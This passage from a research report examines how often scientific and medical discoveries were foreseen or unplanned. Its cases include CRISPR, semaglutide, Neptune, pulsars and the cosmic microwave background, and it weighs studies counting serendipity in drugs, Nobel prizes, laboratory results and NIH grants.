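Newer treatments avoid some of Casgevy's limitations. Base editing changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. Beam could apply for US approval of its base editing therapy for sickle cell disease by the end of the year (Gardner, *Beam's base editing therapy for sickle cell hits goal in pivotal trial*, 2026). Intellia's lonvo-z edits liver cells inside the body to prevent attacks of hereditary angioedema, a dangerous swelling disorder. It reduced attacks by 87% in its final-stage trial, and the FDA is due to decide on it by 10 March 2027 (Nexithon Technologies, *The First CRISPR Drug That Edits You From the Inside*, 2026). The edit is permanent, so doctors could not undo it if it caused harm.

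In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a base editor built for his mutation. The FDA has since proposed a way to approve therapies that vary with patients' mutations (Jensen 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*). Once chemists can change only the RNA in a treatment, they can state in advance which gene they will edit and what should happen.

### Lizard venom and weight loss

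Most of the work behind semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, began with a known puzzle about hormones, although the popular history starts with the Gila monster, a venomous North American lizard. In 1964 researchers found that sugar triggers more insulin when swallowed than when put straight into a vein, so something in the gut had to be signalling to the pancreas. In the early 1980s Joel Habener's group in Boston and others sequenced the gene for the hormone glucagon and found that it also encoded previously unknown relatives of glucagon, including GLP-1. By 1987 Svetlana Mojsov, working with Habener, and Jens Juul Holst's group in Copenhagen had separately shown that the active form of GLP-1 makes the pancreas release insulin.

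GLP-1 was an obvious candidate for treating diabetes, but the body destroys it within minutes. Around 1990 Pfizer dropped an early project on it, doubting that there was a market for an injected diabetes drug other than insulin.

John Eng, a doctor at a veterans' hospital in the Bronx, was looking for new hormones with a chemical test he had devised. He tried Gila monster venom because others had found that it affected the pancreas. In 1992 he reported a substance in it, exendin-4, that resembled the hormone GLP-1 and lasted for hours. A synthetic version, exenatide, became the first drug of this type in 2005. Meanwhile, Novo Nordisk had attached a fatty acid to a slightly altered form of human GLP-1 so that it would bind to a blood protein and last longer. The company developed liraglutide and later semaglutide this way. The venom provided the first drug and early proof that the approach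 worked, but liraglutide, approved in Europe in 2009, would probably have arrived without it.

The effect on weight was partly expected. In 1996 Stephen Bloom's group in London found that GLP-1 injected into the brains of hungry rats made them eat less. A shortened form of the substance Eng found in venom blocks GLP-1, and it made well-fed rats eat more. Two years later, a Danish trial found that 20 healthy men ate about 12% less at a meal when given an infusion of GLP-1. Researchers therefore knew that GLP-1 could reduce eating well before exenatide went on sale, whereas doctors discovered minoxidil's effect on hair by accident, in patients.

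The size of the effect was harder to foresee. People in the main obesity trial of liraglutide lost about 8% of their weight. Novo Nordisk designed semaglutide mainly so that people could inject it weekly instead of daily, but people taking it lost about 15%, compared with 2% on placebo. Tirzepatide, which also imitates a second gut hormone, raised the loss to about 21% at the highest dose.

### Does this make curiosity indispensable?

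Brock, Freeze and Eng received the Golden Goose Award in 2013. American scientific and policy groups give it to publicly funded research that looked obscure and later proved valuable. Congressman Jim Cooper, who came up with the award, argued that being unable to predict the next miracle is no reason to stop funding research. Lander similarly concluded from CRISPR that medical breakthroughs often have completely unpredictable origins.

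Such an award cannot show how often obscure research proves useful, because it goes only to research that did. Brock's 1985 review lists 17 then recently discovered heat-loving species, none of which became nearly as important as *Thermus aquaticus*. To estimate the return, one would have to start from everything funded at a given time, as was attempted in a study of NIH grants. The award's selection of successes matters less for Cooper's narrower point, since one good example is enough to show that a valuable use can be impossible to predict.

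Much of the work was also driven less purely by curiosity than the argument requires. According to WBUR (2016), Lander himself attributed the early work on CRISPR to a mixture of curiosity, defence against biological weapons and the wish to make better yoghurt. Eng was working in a hospital and looking for hormones.

There were other routes to a heat-stable polymerase. Brock and Freeze also found their bacterium in hot tap water, far from any spring, and *Extremophiles and biotechnology* names two other heat-loving microbes whose polymerases are now used for PCR. Without a heat-stable polymerase, PCR would still have worked, but slowly and less accurately. Without CRISPR, gene editing would have continued with TALENs, at greater cost. It is harder to see how a planned programme could have replaced the general knowledge behind these tools. Cetus could search for a heat-stable polymerase because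 biologists had already shown that bacteria live in nearly boiling water.

Nineteen years passed between Brock and Freeze's find and its use in PCR, but nobody needed a heat-stable polymerase for PCR before 1983, and Cetus had one within about three years. Marraffini and Sontheimer suggested in print that CRISPR could edit genes 21 years after Ishino found the repeats, but only three years after CRISPR's function became known in 2005. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that CRISPR editing could have come earlier. If so, most of the time to be saved lay in working out what the repeats were for. Kleppe's idea is the better example of an available use that nobody took up, though cheap primers were missing for much of those 12 years.

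These cases are therefore good evidence for funding some research without a stated use, and for keeping its results where others can find them, as Brock and Freeze did with their cultures. They don't help much in deciding how much of this research to fund, and they are weak evidence that any particular discovery could have come only from curiosity.

| Advance | Aim | Route foreseen? | Finding foreseen? | Use foreseen? |
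|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thermus aquaticus* | Study microbes in hot springs | Yes | No, not life at such heat | Not in copying DNA |
| PCR | Detect changes in genes | Mostly, from 1971 | Yes, but not the scale of copying | Partly, for making more DNA |
| Taq polymerase in PCR | Replace an enzyme that heat destroyed | Yes | Yes | Yes, once PCR existed |
| CRISPR repeats | Study an *E. coli* gene | No | No | No |
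| CRISPR gene editing | Cut DNA at a chosen place | Not before 2008 | Yes, by then, though some experts had doubts | Yes, long before CRISPR |
| Exenatide | Find new hormones | Partly, from earlier work on venom | No | Yes, for diabetes, from work on GLP-1 |
| Liraglutide and semaglutide | Make GLP-1 last longer | Yes | Yes, but not how much weight people would lose | Yes, diabetes from 1987 and appetite from 1996 |

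## Physics and astronomy: predicted and unexpected discoveries

Physicists have several times used theory to work out that something must exist, and roughly what it would be like, before anybody had recognised it. Thomas Brock had no such theory for predicting what would live in a hot spring. But physicists have also made discoveries as unexpected as that of cisplatin, and in astronomy surprises seem to be at least as common as successful predictions.

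### Predicted discoveries

By the 1840s, Uranus was drifting from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each attributed this to the pull of an unknown planet and used Newton's law of gravitation to calculate its position. Le Verrier sent his result to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. On 23 September 1846, the day the letter arrived, Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position, using an ordinary telescope and a new star chart. However, the orbit Le Verrier had calculated was about a fifth too large. He later tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's motion in the same way, by predicting a planet inside Mercury's orbit. No such planet exists, and the anomaly turned out to be an effect of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

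Paul Dirac predicted the positron while trying to describe the electron. In 1928 he found an equation for the electron that fitted both quantum mechanics and special relativity, but it had twice as many solutions as he needed, and the extra ones gave the electron negative energy. He first tried to link them to protons, but other physicists objected that the particle must have the same mass as an electron, and protons are about 1,800 times heavier. In 1931 Dirac accepted this and predicted an "anti-electron" with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson found it a year later while measuring the energies of cosmic rays, which are particles from space. He used a cloud chamber, in which particles leave visible trails, inside a strong magnet. One trail curved in the direction expected of a positive particle but was much too long for a proton.

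Physicists found the Higgs boson 48 years after predicting it. The theory specified nearly all its properties except its mass. For any given mass, physicists could calculate how often the boson would decay into each kind of lighter particle, but without knowing the mass, they did not know how powerful an accelerator they would need to make it. They used successive accelerators to rule out one range of masses after another. In 2012, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring, found the boson at about 133 times the mass of a proton.

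Einstein predicted gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, in 1916. His equations give the exact size of the effect, which is tiny. The first evidence was indirect and came from a pulsar orbiting another star, which Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor found in 1974 with the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. *The exploration of the unknown* (Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues, 2009) recounts that Hulse and Taylor predicted the orbit would shrink as the waves carried energy away, and that measurements showed this by 1978. Direct detection took until September 2015, when LIGO's two American detectors, which have arms four kilometres long, recorded a change in length several hundred times smaller than a proton. The signal matched calculations for two merging black holes, though the black holes were heavier than most astronomers had expected.

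The time between a prediction and its confirmation depended mostly on when the necessary instruments became available. Astronomers could already see Neptune with the telescopes of the 1790s, and Jérôme Lalande recorded it in 1795 but mistook it for a star. LIGO needed lasers to detect gravitational waves, and lasers did not exist before 1960.

### Unexpected discoveries

After Röntgen announced X-rays, Henri Becquerel in Paris tested whether minerals that glow after exposure to light also emit X-rays. He laid a uranium salt on a photographic plate wrapped in black paper and left it in the sun, and the plate darkened as he had hoped. In late February 1896 the weather was cloudy, so he put another plate prepared the same way in a drawer. He developed it on 1 March, expecting a faint image at most, and found a strong one. The uranium was giving off radiation without any sunlight. Abel Niépce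 de Saint-Victor had reported a similar effect around 1860, but nobody had worked out the cause.

The discovery of pulsars followed from a smaller surprise. In the early 1960s Margaret Clark, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed that the signals from some radio sources flickered every second or two. Gas streaming from the Sun causes this flicker, much as air makes stars twinkle. Antony Hewish designed a telescope to study it that responded faster than most radio telescopes. In 1967 his student Jocelyn Bell was checking miles of the telescope's paper charts by eye when she noticed some "scruff" that came back each day in step with the stars, not the Sun. The scruff was a series of pulses 1.3 seconds apart.

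Astronomers soon explained pulsars as spinning neutron stars, the collapsed remains of exploded stars. Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky had proposed neutron stars in a paper in the 1930s, but Kellermann and colleagues report that Bell and Hewish did not know of it. Fabian (2009), in *Serendipity in Astronomy*, writes that such small objects had seemed impossible to observe. He thinks journals would have been right to reject a paper predicting that they would be detected.

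Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, were looking for a superconductor that worked at higher temperatures than those already known, and they found one. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but in 1985 the best one known worked only below about 23 kelvin (−250°C), and many physicists doubted that any could work much above 30. Bednorz and Müller cooled one metal oxide after another and measured its resistance. Few others thought oxides promising, because most barely conduct electricity. In January 1986 the resistance of an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper began to fall steeply at about 35 kelvin. A year later, other researchers had a related material that worked at 93 kelvin, warm enough to be cooled with cheap liquid nitrogen. Physicists still do not agree on how these materials work.

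In the 1990s two teams of astronomers set out to measure how much gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. They used exploding stars of a type that all reach nearly the same brightness, so one that looks fainter must be farther away. They compared each star's distance with how much the expansion had stretched its light. In 1998 both teams reported that the expansion was speeding up, because the distant explosions were fainter, and therefore farther away, than they would be if it were slowing. Astronomers call the unknown cause dark energy.

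The accelerating expansion of the universe astonished both teams, but at least a few qualified people had foreseen it. In 1917 Einstein added a term to his equations that can push space apart, though he later dropped it. In 1995 Lawrence Krauss and Michael Turner argued that the age and structure of the universe made best sense if this term was large, which would make the expansion accelerate. The term may not be the full explanation. In March 2025 the DESI survey team reported signs that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, has weakened over time, although the evidence fell short of what physicists normally require for a discovery.

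### The cosmic microwave background

The young universe was hot and full of light. Its expansion has since stretched that light into faint microwaves that reach us from every direction. Harwit (2003), in *The Growth of Astrophysical Understanding*, credits George Gamow, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman with predicting this background radiation in the late 1940s. Alpher and Herman put its temperature at about 5 kelvin, compared with the modern figure of 2.7.

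Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, did not know of the prediction. In 1964 they were trying to explain excess noise in an antenna the laboratory had built for satellite communication, and they ruled out every fault they could think of. Robert Dicke's group at nearby Princeton had not heard of Gamow's work either, but had reached the same idea and was building a receiver to look for the radiation. Dicke's group explained the noise to Penzias and Wilson.

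Others had come close to discovering the cosmic microwave background. Kellermann and colleagues recall that in 1941 Andrew McKellar found molecules between the stars at 2.3 kelvin, with no apparent source of heat. In 1946 Dicke had a receiver that could have detected the background. In 1961 the Bell engineer E. A. Ohm reported excess noise in an antenna. Two Soviet scientists looking for the radiation read Ohm's paper but mistranslated it and concluded that the noise came from the atmosphere.

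*Big and Small* (Ekers 2010) calls the discovery of the cosmic microwave background a "serendipitous observation of a predicted phenomenon". That seems right. Penzias and Wilson found the radiation through work that had nothing to do with cosmology, but others had already predicted it and recognized that it would be a trace of the Big Bang. Dicke's prediction had not been forgotten, so it counts even if forgotten predictions are excluded. His group would probably have found the radiation within a year or two without Penzias and Wilson.

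### How many discoveries were surprises?

The counts depend on how such cases are classified. In *The Exploration of the Unknown*, Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues list 17 key discoveries in radio astronomy and judge that 11 did not result directly from theory. Theorists had predicted two of those 11, including the microwave background, but the discoverers did not use the predictions. If those two count as foreseen, at most nine of the 17 were unforeseen.

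Theoretical predictions have also delayed discoveries. In 1968 an American observatory rejected a proposal to look for radio signals from water in space, because calculations suggested that the signals would be too weak. Another group then found strong signals with a much smaller antenna. Fabian gives a similar explanation for the late discovery of planets around normal stars. Astronomers expected other systems to resemble ours, with giant planets on slow, distant orbits. The first planet found, in 1995, was a giant that circled its star in four days. In 1952 Otto Struve had suggested looking for giant planets in close orbits, but hardly anyone did.

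The astrophysicist Martin Harwit's 1981 book *Cosmic Discovery* has case histories of 43 major phenomena from all branches of astronomy. According to a review by Reeve, Harwit found that the most important discoveries came soon after a big technical advance, that physicists and engineers from outside astronomy often made them, and that many involved military equipment. Harwit wrote in 2003 that most of the discoveries he had catalogued came as "huge surprises".

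Harwit also estimated how many phenomena remain to be found. Astronomy's *Discovering the path to discovery* (2005) compares his method to collecting baseball cards. The more duplicates turn up, the closer a collection is to complete. In astronomy, a duplicate is a phenomenon discovered independently with two very different kinds of instrument.

Suppose astronomers have found 36 phenomena in one way and nine in two ways (these numbers are invented). If discoveries occur at random, at an average of *m* per phenomenon, the Poisson distribution gives the share of phenomena not yet found as e^−*m*, the share found in one way as *m*e^−*m* and the share found in two ways as (*m*²/2)e^−*m*. The ratio of the third share to the second is *m*/2. Here that ratio is 9/36, so *m* is 0.5. The share still undiscovered is then e^−0.5, or about 61%, and astronomers have found the other 39%.

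In the 1980s, Harwit and Roger Hildebrand estimated that astronomers had discovered between a tenth and a third of all astronomical phenomena, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are there many more astronomical discoveries out there?* Harwit's estimate in 2003 was 30 to 40%. By 2021, he counted 60 known phenomena out of about 100, according to *Astronomy's upper bounds* (Moran, 2022).

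These figures are rough. The method assumes that every phenomenon is equally easy to find. If the remaining ones are harder to find, as is likely, it underestimates how many are left. The count also depends on what is treated as one phenomenon. Fabian objects that Harwit gave all phenomena equal weight and therefore expected discoveries to slow down too soon. An estimate of how many phenomena remain does not show how many past discoveries were foreseen.

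Norris (2016), in *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data*, compared ten major discoveries by the Hubble Space Telescope, chosen by *National Geographic* in 2005, with the goals in the telescope's funding proposal. Only one, a better measurement of how fast the universe is expanding, was a key project in the proposal. Individual scientists had planned four more, such as measuring the masses of giant black holes. The other five were unplanned, including Hubble's part in the discovery of dark energy, its only finding to lead to a Nobel Prize.

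Norris admits that the magazine's list is subjective, and it has only ten items. The five "unplanned" ones also differ in kind. One is the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, which hit Jupiter in 1994. Astronomers knew of the impact about a year ahead and prepared to watch, but nobody could have included it in a proposal written before the comet's discovery. Another is Hubble's long exposures of apparently empty patches of sky, which astronomers took deliberately to see what was there.

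*Hubble*'s early projects met its stated goals, according to *From Cosmic Birth to Living Earths* (2015), so the unplanned discoveries did not replace the planned ones. At another telescope, Arecibo, a design error may have made a discovery possible. Kellermann and colleagues recount that William Gordon designed Arecibo to study the upper atmosphere and overestimated how large the dish had to be. A correct calculation would have led to a much smaller dish, perhaps too small to find Hulse and Taylor's pulsar.

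### Searching for anomalies automatically

Unlike Bell, modern astronomers cannot look at all their data. Norris's survey, the Evolutionary Map of the Universe, was expected to detect about 70 million radio sources, when astronomers knew of only 2.5 million. He warned that researchers who search a database only to answer specific questions will miss whatever they did not think to look for. He proposed two kinds of automatic search. One looks for objects unlike any known type. The other compares the whole survey with a sky simulated from current theory and flags differences, a method that might have detected dark energy.

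In an early test, Norris's group hid artificial discoveries in data and invited machine-learning specialists to find them. The results were disappointing, mainly because "discovering the unexpected is harder than expected". When the survey's first images arrived in 2019, people found its best-known surprise by eye: faint rings of radio emission, now called odd radio circles. Norris had earlier used a faint ring as an example of something ordinary software would miss, though he had no reason to think such rings existed. Volunteers have made similar finds. *AI and Citizen Science for Serendipity* (Ponti, Skarpeti and Kestemont, 2022) describes how people sorting pictures of galaxies for the Galaxy Zoo project noticed the small green ones now called Green Peas.

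The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first images in June 2025. Its survey will photograph the whole visible southern sky every few nights for ten years. A search for anomalies in its data works roughly like this:

1. Software subtracts an older image of the same patch of sky from the new one, and sends out an alert for anything that has moved or changed in brightness. There can be millions of alerts a night.
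2. Other systems, called brokers, match each alert with existing catalogues and calculate properties such as colour and speed of change.
3. A program ranks the objects by how unusual they are. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly picks a property and splits the objects at a random value. An ordinary object has many close neighbours, so it takes many splits to separate it from them. An odd one is soon alone.
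4. Astronomers look at the highest-ranked objects and mark the interesting ones, and the program adjusts its ranking.

The last step matters because most oddities are faults in the instrument or images. The search can miss anything that looks normal in the chosen properties or that earlier processing has removed.

Rubin's first images, from about ten hours of observations in spring 2025, unexpectedly revealed an asteroid 710 metres across, 2025 MN45, that spins once every 1.88 minutes. Most asteroids of that size are thought to be loose piles of rubble, which would fly apart if they spun faster than about once every two hours, so this one must be unusually strong. Astronomers announced the discovery in January 2026. They made it by measuring the spin of many asteroids, not by using an anomaly-detection program.

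Programs that search for anomalies have had successes. In January 2026, the European Space Agency announced that two of its researchers had used a neural network to search nearly 100 million small images from Hubble's archive in two and a half days. After checking the top candidates by eye, they confirmed more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of them not previously described in the scientific literature. Most belonged to known types, such as merging galaxies, but a few dozen fitted no category.

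### Why physics has more exact predictions than medicine

Ekers points out that a theory with few degrees of freedom (things that can vary independently) has only a few solutions, so observers can test them. If many things can vary, theorists can predict almost anything, and each prediction is worth less. All electrons are identical, and Le Verrier had to consider only a handful of planets. A drug, however, enters a body with thousands of kinds of interacting proteins that vary between patients. Nobody had an equation to predict that a tuberculosis drug would relieve depression.

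How well a discovery can be predicted depends more on the simplicity of the system than on the field. Hounsfield could predict how well CT would distinguish tissues because X-ray absorption follows a simple law. Within physics, some superconductors are easier to predict than others. In 2014 theorists in China calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur under very high pressure would become a superconductor at between 191 and 204 kelvin, and an experiment the next year found superconductivity at 203 kelvin. The calculation was possible because the standard theory of superconductivity applies to that compound. The theory does not work for the copper oxides, in which the electrons affect each other too strongly, so researchers had to find those by trial.

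Physics also looks more predictable than it is because people remember the predictions that came true. The Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson, but it has found none of the "supersymmetric" particles that many physicists also expected.

In the table, "use" includes scientific value where a discovery has no practical application.

| Discovery | Aim | Route foreseen? | Finding foreseen? | Use foreseen? |
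|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Explain the drift of Uranus | Yes | Yes, but not the size of its orbit | Yes, as a test of Newton's law |
| Positron | Measure cosmic rays | No | Yes, from 1931 | Not in medical scanners |
| Gravitational waves | Detect them | Yes, after decades of design | Yes, but not such heavy black holes | Yes, as a test of Einstein's theory |
| Higgs boson | Find it | Yes | Yes, but not its mass | Yes, to complete a theory |
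| Radioactivity | See whether glowing minerals emit X-rays | No | No | No |
| Pulsars | Study flickering radio sources | No | Neutron stars, but not their pulses | No |
| High-temperature superconductors | Find superconductors that work when warmer | Partly | Hoped for, but few expected it in oxides | Yes |
| Accelerating expansion | Measure how fast expansion was slowing | Yes | Yes, by a few cosmologists | Yes, by the same few |
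| Cosmic microwave background | Explain noise in an antenna | No | Yes, from the 1940s | Yes, as evidence of the Big Bang |
| Odd radio circles | Map galaxies and look for surprises | Partly, but people found them by eye | No | None yet |

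## What counts of unplanned discoveries show

The counts in astronomy covered a few dozen discoveries at most. Other researchers have counted drugs, major discoveries, laboratory results, patents and papers, and their figures for the unplanned share range from less than 1% to 70%. The figures vary mostly because the researchers counted different things and used different definitions of "unplanned".

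### Drugs

In *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (2012), Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson searched three books on the history of drugs and one scientific paper for discoveries that involved both a chance event and somebody who realised its potential. They kept only approved small-molecule drugs still in use, which left 84 of the 1,437 on the market. Of these, 31 began with an incident in the laboratory, as cisplatin did. The other 53 turned out to help with a condition their developers had not considered. Dimenhydrinate (Dramamine), for example, was developed as an antihistamine, but a participant in a clinical trial noticed that it prevented travel sickness.

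They then used a computer search to find derivatives, meaning drugs with a similar structure to one of the 84 and the same medical use. There were 263. The same data therefore give very different percentages, depending on where the counting stops:

| What is included | All drugs (1,437) | Cancer drugs (88) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory incidents only | 31 (2.2%) | 5 (5.7%) |
| Clinical finds as well | 84 (5.8%) | 13 (14.8%) |
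| Derivatives as well | 347 (24.1%) | 31 (35.2%) |

The bottom row, which people usually quote, includes derivatives, so it counts how many of today's drugs have an accident somewhere in their ancestry rather than how many were surprises themselves. Amoxicillin, for example, was little surprise, because the chemists who made it from penicillin knew what they wanted and what it would be for. Just four starting drugs (penicillin, chlordiazepoxide, promethazine and sulfanilamide) account for 74 of the 263 derivatives. Planned discoveries have descendants too, and many drugs descend from both a plan and an accident, so a similar count of planned ancestry could easily come to far more than the remaining 76%.

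Some of the classifications are doubtful. The list includes imatinib among the drugs that proved useful for something other than their original purpose. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) opens with the same drug as an example of a treatment that a company developed from a known disease mechanism. Its later use against stromal tumours was not accidental either. The list also includes haloperidol, although Janssen was looking for an antipsychotic.

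Captopril and sorafenib are harder to judge because both had a surprise in their history, but the companies were looking for roughly what they found. In the 1960s, Sérgio Ferreira found a substance in Brazilian viper venom that unexpectedly proved to block an enzyme that raises blood pressure. Miguel Ondetti and David Cushman, at the American company Squibb, designed captopril in the 1970s to block the same enzyme, and textbooks treat it as an early success of rational design. Bayer and its partner Onyx found sorafenib by screening for compounds that block a kinase called Raf. Later tests showed that it also blocks receptors that help tumours grow blood vessels, which probably explains much of its effect on kidney cancer.

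These doubts make little difference to the total. Removing imatinib, haloperidol, captopril, sorafenib, their nine derivatives and one duplicate (dicoumarol is listed both separately and as a derivative of warfarin) lowers the share only from 24.1% to 23.2%. Including derivatives matters much more, because it quadruples the count. A few doubtful entries could change the cancer figures more, because the numbers are small. The 13 cancer drugs include aspirin but not procarbazine, a lymphoma drug listed under the nervous system.

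Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues also state that all 53 clinical finds were pseudoserendipitous. That seems backwards, because Roberts used the term for lucky routes to an existing goal, and the 53 were listed because they helped with something other than the original goal, as sildenafil did with impotence. If a goal counted as existing whenever somebody, somewhere, wanted it met, hardly any useful medical discovery would count as true serendipity.

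The authors suspect that their figure is too low, because researchers may leave accidents out of their reports. That is plausible, but their sources could also make the figure too high. One of the three books is called *Happy Accidents*, and a writer collecting such stories has little reason to exclude doubtful ones. The comparison between fields is probably more reliable than the totals. Drugs for the nervous system make up 17 of the 53 clinical finds, which fits the history of psychiatry, where researchers had few useful laboratory tests.

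### Major discoveries and new tools

Alexander Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries. They include all 533 that won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022, along with others from leading textbooks and lists of the greatest scientists, according to the blog post *Serendipity Revisited* (2026). Krauss found reports of a serendipitous moment in about one in six of the discoveries.

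Krauss argues that even these discoveries were less random than they look. He says that discoveries people call serendipitous usually come soon after the first use of a powerful new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. His examples include cells, found with the microscope; X-rays, found with the discharge tube; the hepatitis B virus, found with gel diffusion; and the first planet around another normal star, found with an advanced spectrograph. Harwit found a similar pattern in astronomy.

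The spectrograph fits this account well, since it was only about two years old when astronomers used it to find the planet. The other modern examples fit less well. Physicists had been using discharge tubes like Röntgen's for about two decades, and gel diffusion was about 15 years old when Blumberg found the Australia antigen. Bacteriologists had used culture dishes like Fleming's for 40 years. Krauss's claim that others could have made the same discoveries is more convincing, as Goodspeed's forgotten X-ray plate suggests.

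The publisher's description of Krauss's book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* makes the stronger claim that a new method or instrument triggered all of the 750 or more discoveries. If a new tool triggered every discovery in a sample, the sample cannot show how much difference tools make. That would also require knowing how many new tools led to nothing important. "Method" is also a broad word, and it would be hard to name an important experiment in which no method was even slightly new.

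Even if Krauss is right, predicting that a better telescope will find something is much easier than predicting what it will find. Tools help explain when a discovery became possible and why several people nearly made it, but they don't show that anyone foresaw it. The argument does matter for funding, because a government can pay for better instruments without knowing what they will reveal. *Serendipity Revisited* adds a concern about who controls the money, since whoever chooses the instruments also influences what remains undiscovered.

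A smaller study gives a much higher share of surprises. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) covers the 53 Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1972 to 2024. The prize committee cited 71 achievements, 33 of which were discoveries of a new kind of thing or a new property. Schindler counted 19 of the 33 (58%) as surprises, meaning physicists observed the phenomenon before explaining it, and 14 as predicted before they were observed. The committee's documents described all 19 as surprising and 13 of the 14 as expected. A second person coded the texts independently and largely agreed.

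Schindler counts a discovery as a surprise if a prediction existed but the discoverers did not use it. That applies to the cosmic microwave background, the first planet around another normal star, and the 1968 experiments that gave the first good evidence for quarks. All three were foreseen under this report's definition, as was the accelerating expansion of the universe. Reclassifying these four would reduce the surprises from 19 to 15 out of 33, or 45%. Including the other 38 achievements, most of which were instruments or general theories, would lower Schindler's original share to 19 out of 71, or 27%.

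Half of Schindler's surprises had a correct explanation within about a year, whereas the median wait between a prediction and its confirmation was 38 years.

The lowest figure for discoveries comes from scientists' own accounts. Juan Miguel Campanario read 205 Citation Classics, a series of short commentaries by scientists on their own highly cited papers. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (Bornmann, 2014) reports that 17 of the commentaries (8.3%) mentioned some kind of serendipity. Nobody had asked the scientists whether chance was involved, so some may not have mentioned it. A paper can also be highly cited because it describes a useful technique, without reporting any discovery.

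### Unexpected results in the laboratory

People often claim that 30 to 50% of scientific discoveries are accidental. Times Higher Education, for instance, mentions observers who attribute "up to 50 per cent" of them to serendipity. The source usually cited is a 2005 book chapter by the psychologists Kevin Dunbar and Jonathan Fugelsang about how scientists and students interpret the unexpected.

Dunbar spent years in laboratories at Stanford University, where he recorded meetings, interviewed researchers and read their notebooks and draft papers. The Varsity's *Learning from our mistakes* (2010) reports that over half of the scientists' findings were unexpected. An account quoted in Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* says that over half of their data were unexpected, and more than 75% in some laboratories.

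Dunbar was therefore counting results, not breakthroughs. A result is unexpected if a control fails, a protein turns up in the wrong place or a chemical has gone off. Suppose a laboratory gets 1,000 results in a year and 500 of them are unexpected. If 450 of those come from faulty methods and 48 are minor puzzles, only two are left that might be discoveries. Suppose the expected results include eight discoveries. Half the laboratory's results were then unexpected, but only a fifth of its discoveries were. (These numbers are invented.)

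Dunbar was mainly interested in what scientists do when a result surprises them. Psychologists had found that people doing science-like tasks sometimes ignore evidence against their hypothesis and sometimes concentrate on it. Baker studied a prominent immunology laboratory to see what working scientists do (*How Scientists Reason*, 1994). Dunbar, Fugelsang and two colleagues reported in 2004 that scientists were often reluctant at first to accept inconsistent data as real, and changed their theories after seeing the same result repeatedly. These observations help explain how people come to recognise an accident as valuable, but they give no estimate of how many discoveries begin that way.

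### Grants and what came of them

The largest count is *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024), which compared 90,962 grants that the NIH awarded between 2008 and 2016 with the resulting papers. The NIH labels each grant with categories such as a disease or a type of research, but it does not label the papers. The researchers therefore trained a program on the grant summaries to assign the same categories to the papers. They called a category unexpected if the paper had it and the grant did not.

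This gave 1.25 million pairings of a grant with a paper. In 70% of them, the paper had at least one unexpected category. Some categories nearly duplicate each other, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health". When the researchers merged similar categories into 32 groups, the figure fell to 58%. Correcting for the program's mistakes lowered the figures to 66% and 55%.

A paper can have an unexpected category and still be about what the grant promised. If a grant is labelled *cancer* and *genetics*, and its paper is labelled *cancer*, *genetics* and *ageing*, the pair counts towards the 70%. Papers with no category in common with their grant made up only 13%, or 11% after merging. Aslan and colleagues accept that their results support both sides of the argument over targeted funding.

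The study measures spillover, in which money given for one subject produces work on another, and this can happen without any surprise. A researcher may have planned the work on ageing all along and left it out of a short summary. According to the study itself, the investigators may not have found their "unexpected" categories unexpected. Many papers also acknowledge more than one grant, and the 1.25 million pairs include only 715,961 different papers. If one grant for diabetes and another for heart disease pay for a planned paper on both, that paper counts as unexpected twice.

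A discovery can also be a surprise without being spillover. If a laboratory with a cancer grant dropped the wrong chemical into a dish and found a new cancer drug, the discovery would not show up as spillover, because both the grant and the paper would be about cancer.

Similar caution applies to patents. Azoulay and colleagues found that half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for a different disease from the one the money was meant for. An earlier study by Bhaven Sampat, who also worked on the Azoulay paper, followed grants through to marketed drugs and, according to a review in Jotwell, treated a change of disease as evidence of serendipity. These studies are good evidence that a funder will miss much of the benefit if it looks only at the disease it paid to study, but much weaker evidence of how often anybody was surprised.

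The NIH awards some grants by asking for proposals on a narrow topic. Papers from these grants were about four percentage points more likely than papers from other grants to have an unexpected category. People who favour undirected research would expect the opposite, but the difference is small, and the study cannot show what caused it. Grants focused on a disease did have a slightly smaller share of unexpected categories, as defenders of basic research would predict.

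### The older dispute over directed research

Politicians and scientists argued about whether research should serve set goals long before anyone had counted unplanned discoveries. In the 1940s, Vannevar Bush defended scientists' freedom, while Senator Harley Kilgore wanted public research money tied to social and economic goals. Harold Varmus sided with Bush in 1997, when he was head of the NIH, and said that research aimed in one direction frequently brings benefits in another. Three studies in the 1960s and 1970s had tried to settle the question by working backwards from successes.

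The US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, whose results Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson summarised in 1967. Teams of scientists and engineers identified about 710 research or development events that had made 20 weapons systems possible. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science accounted for 0.3%, or about two events.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a study called TRACES, published in 1968. It traced 341 key events behind five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video recorder. About 70% of these events were research with no practical aim.

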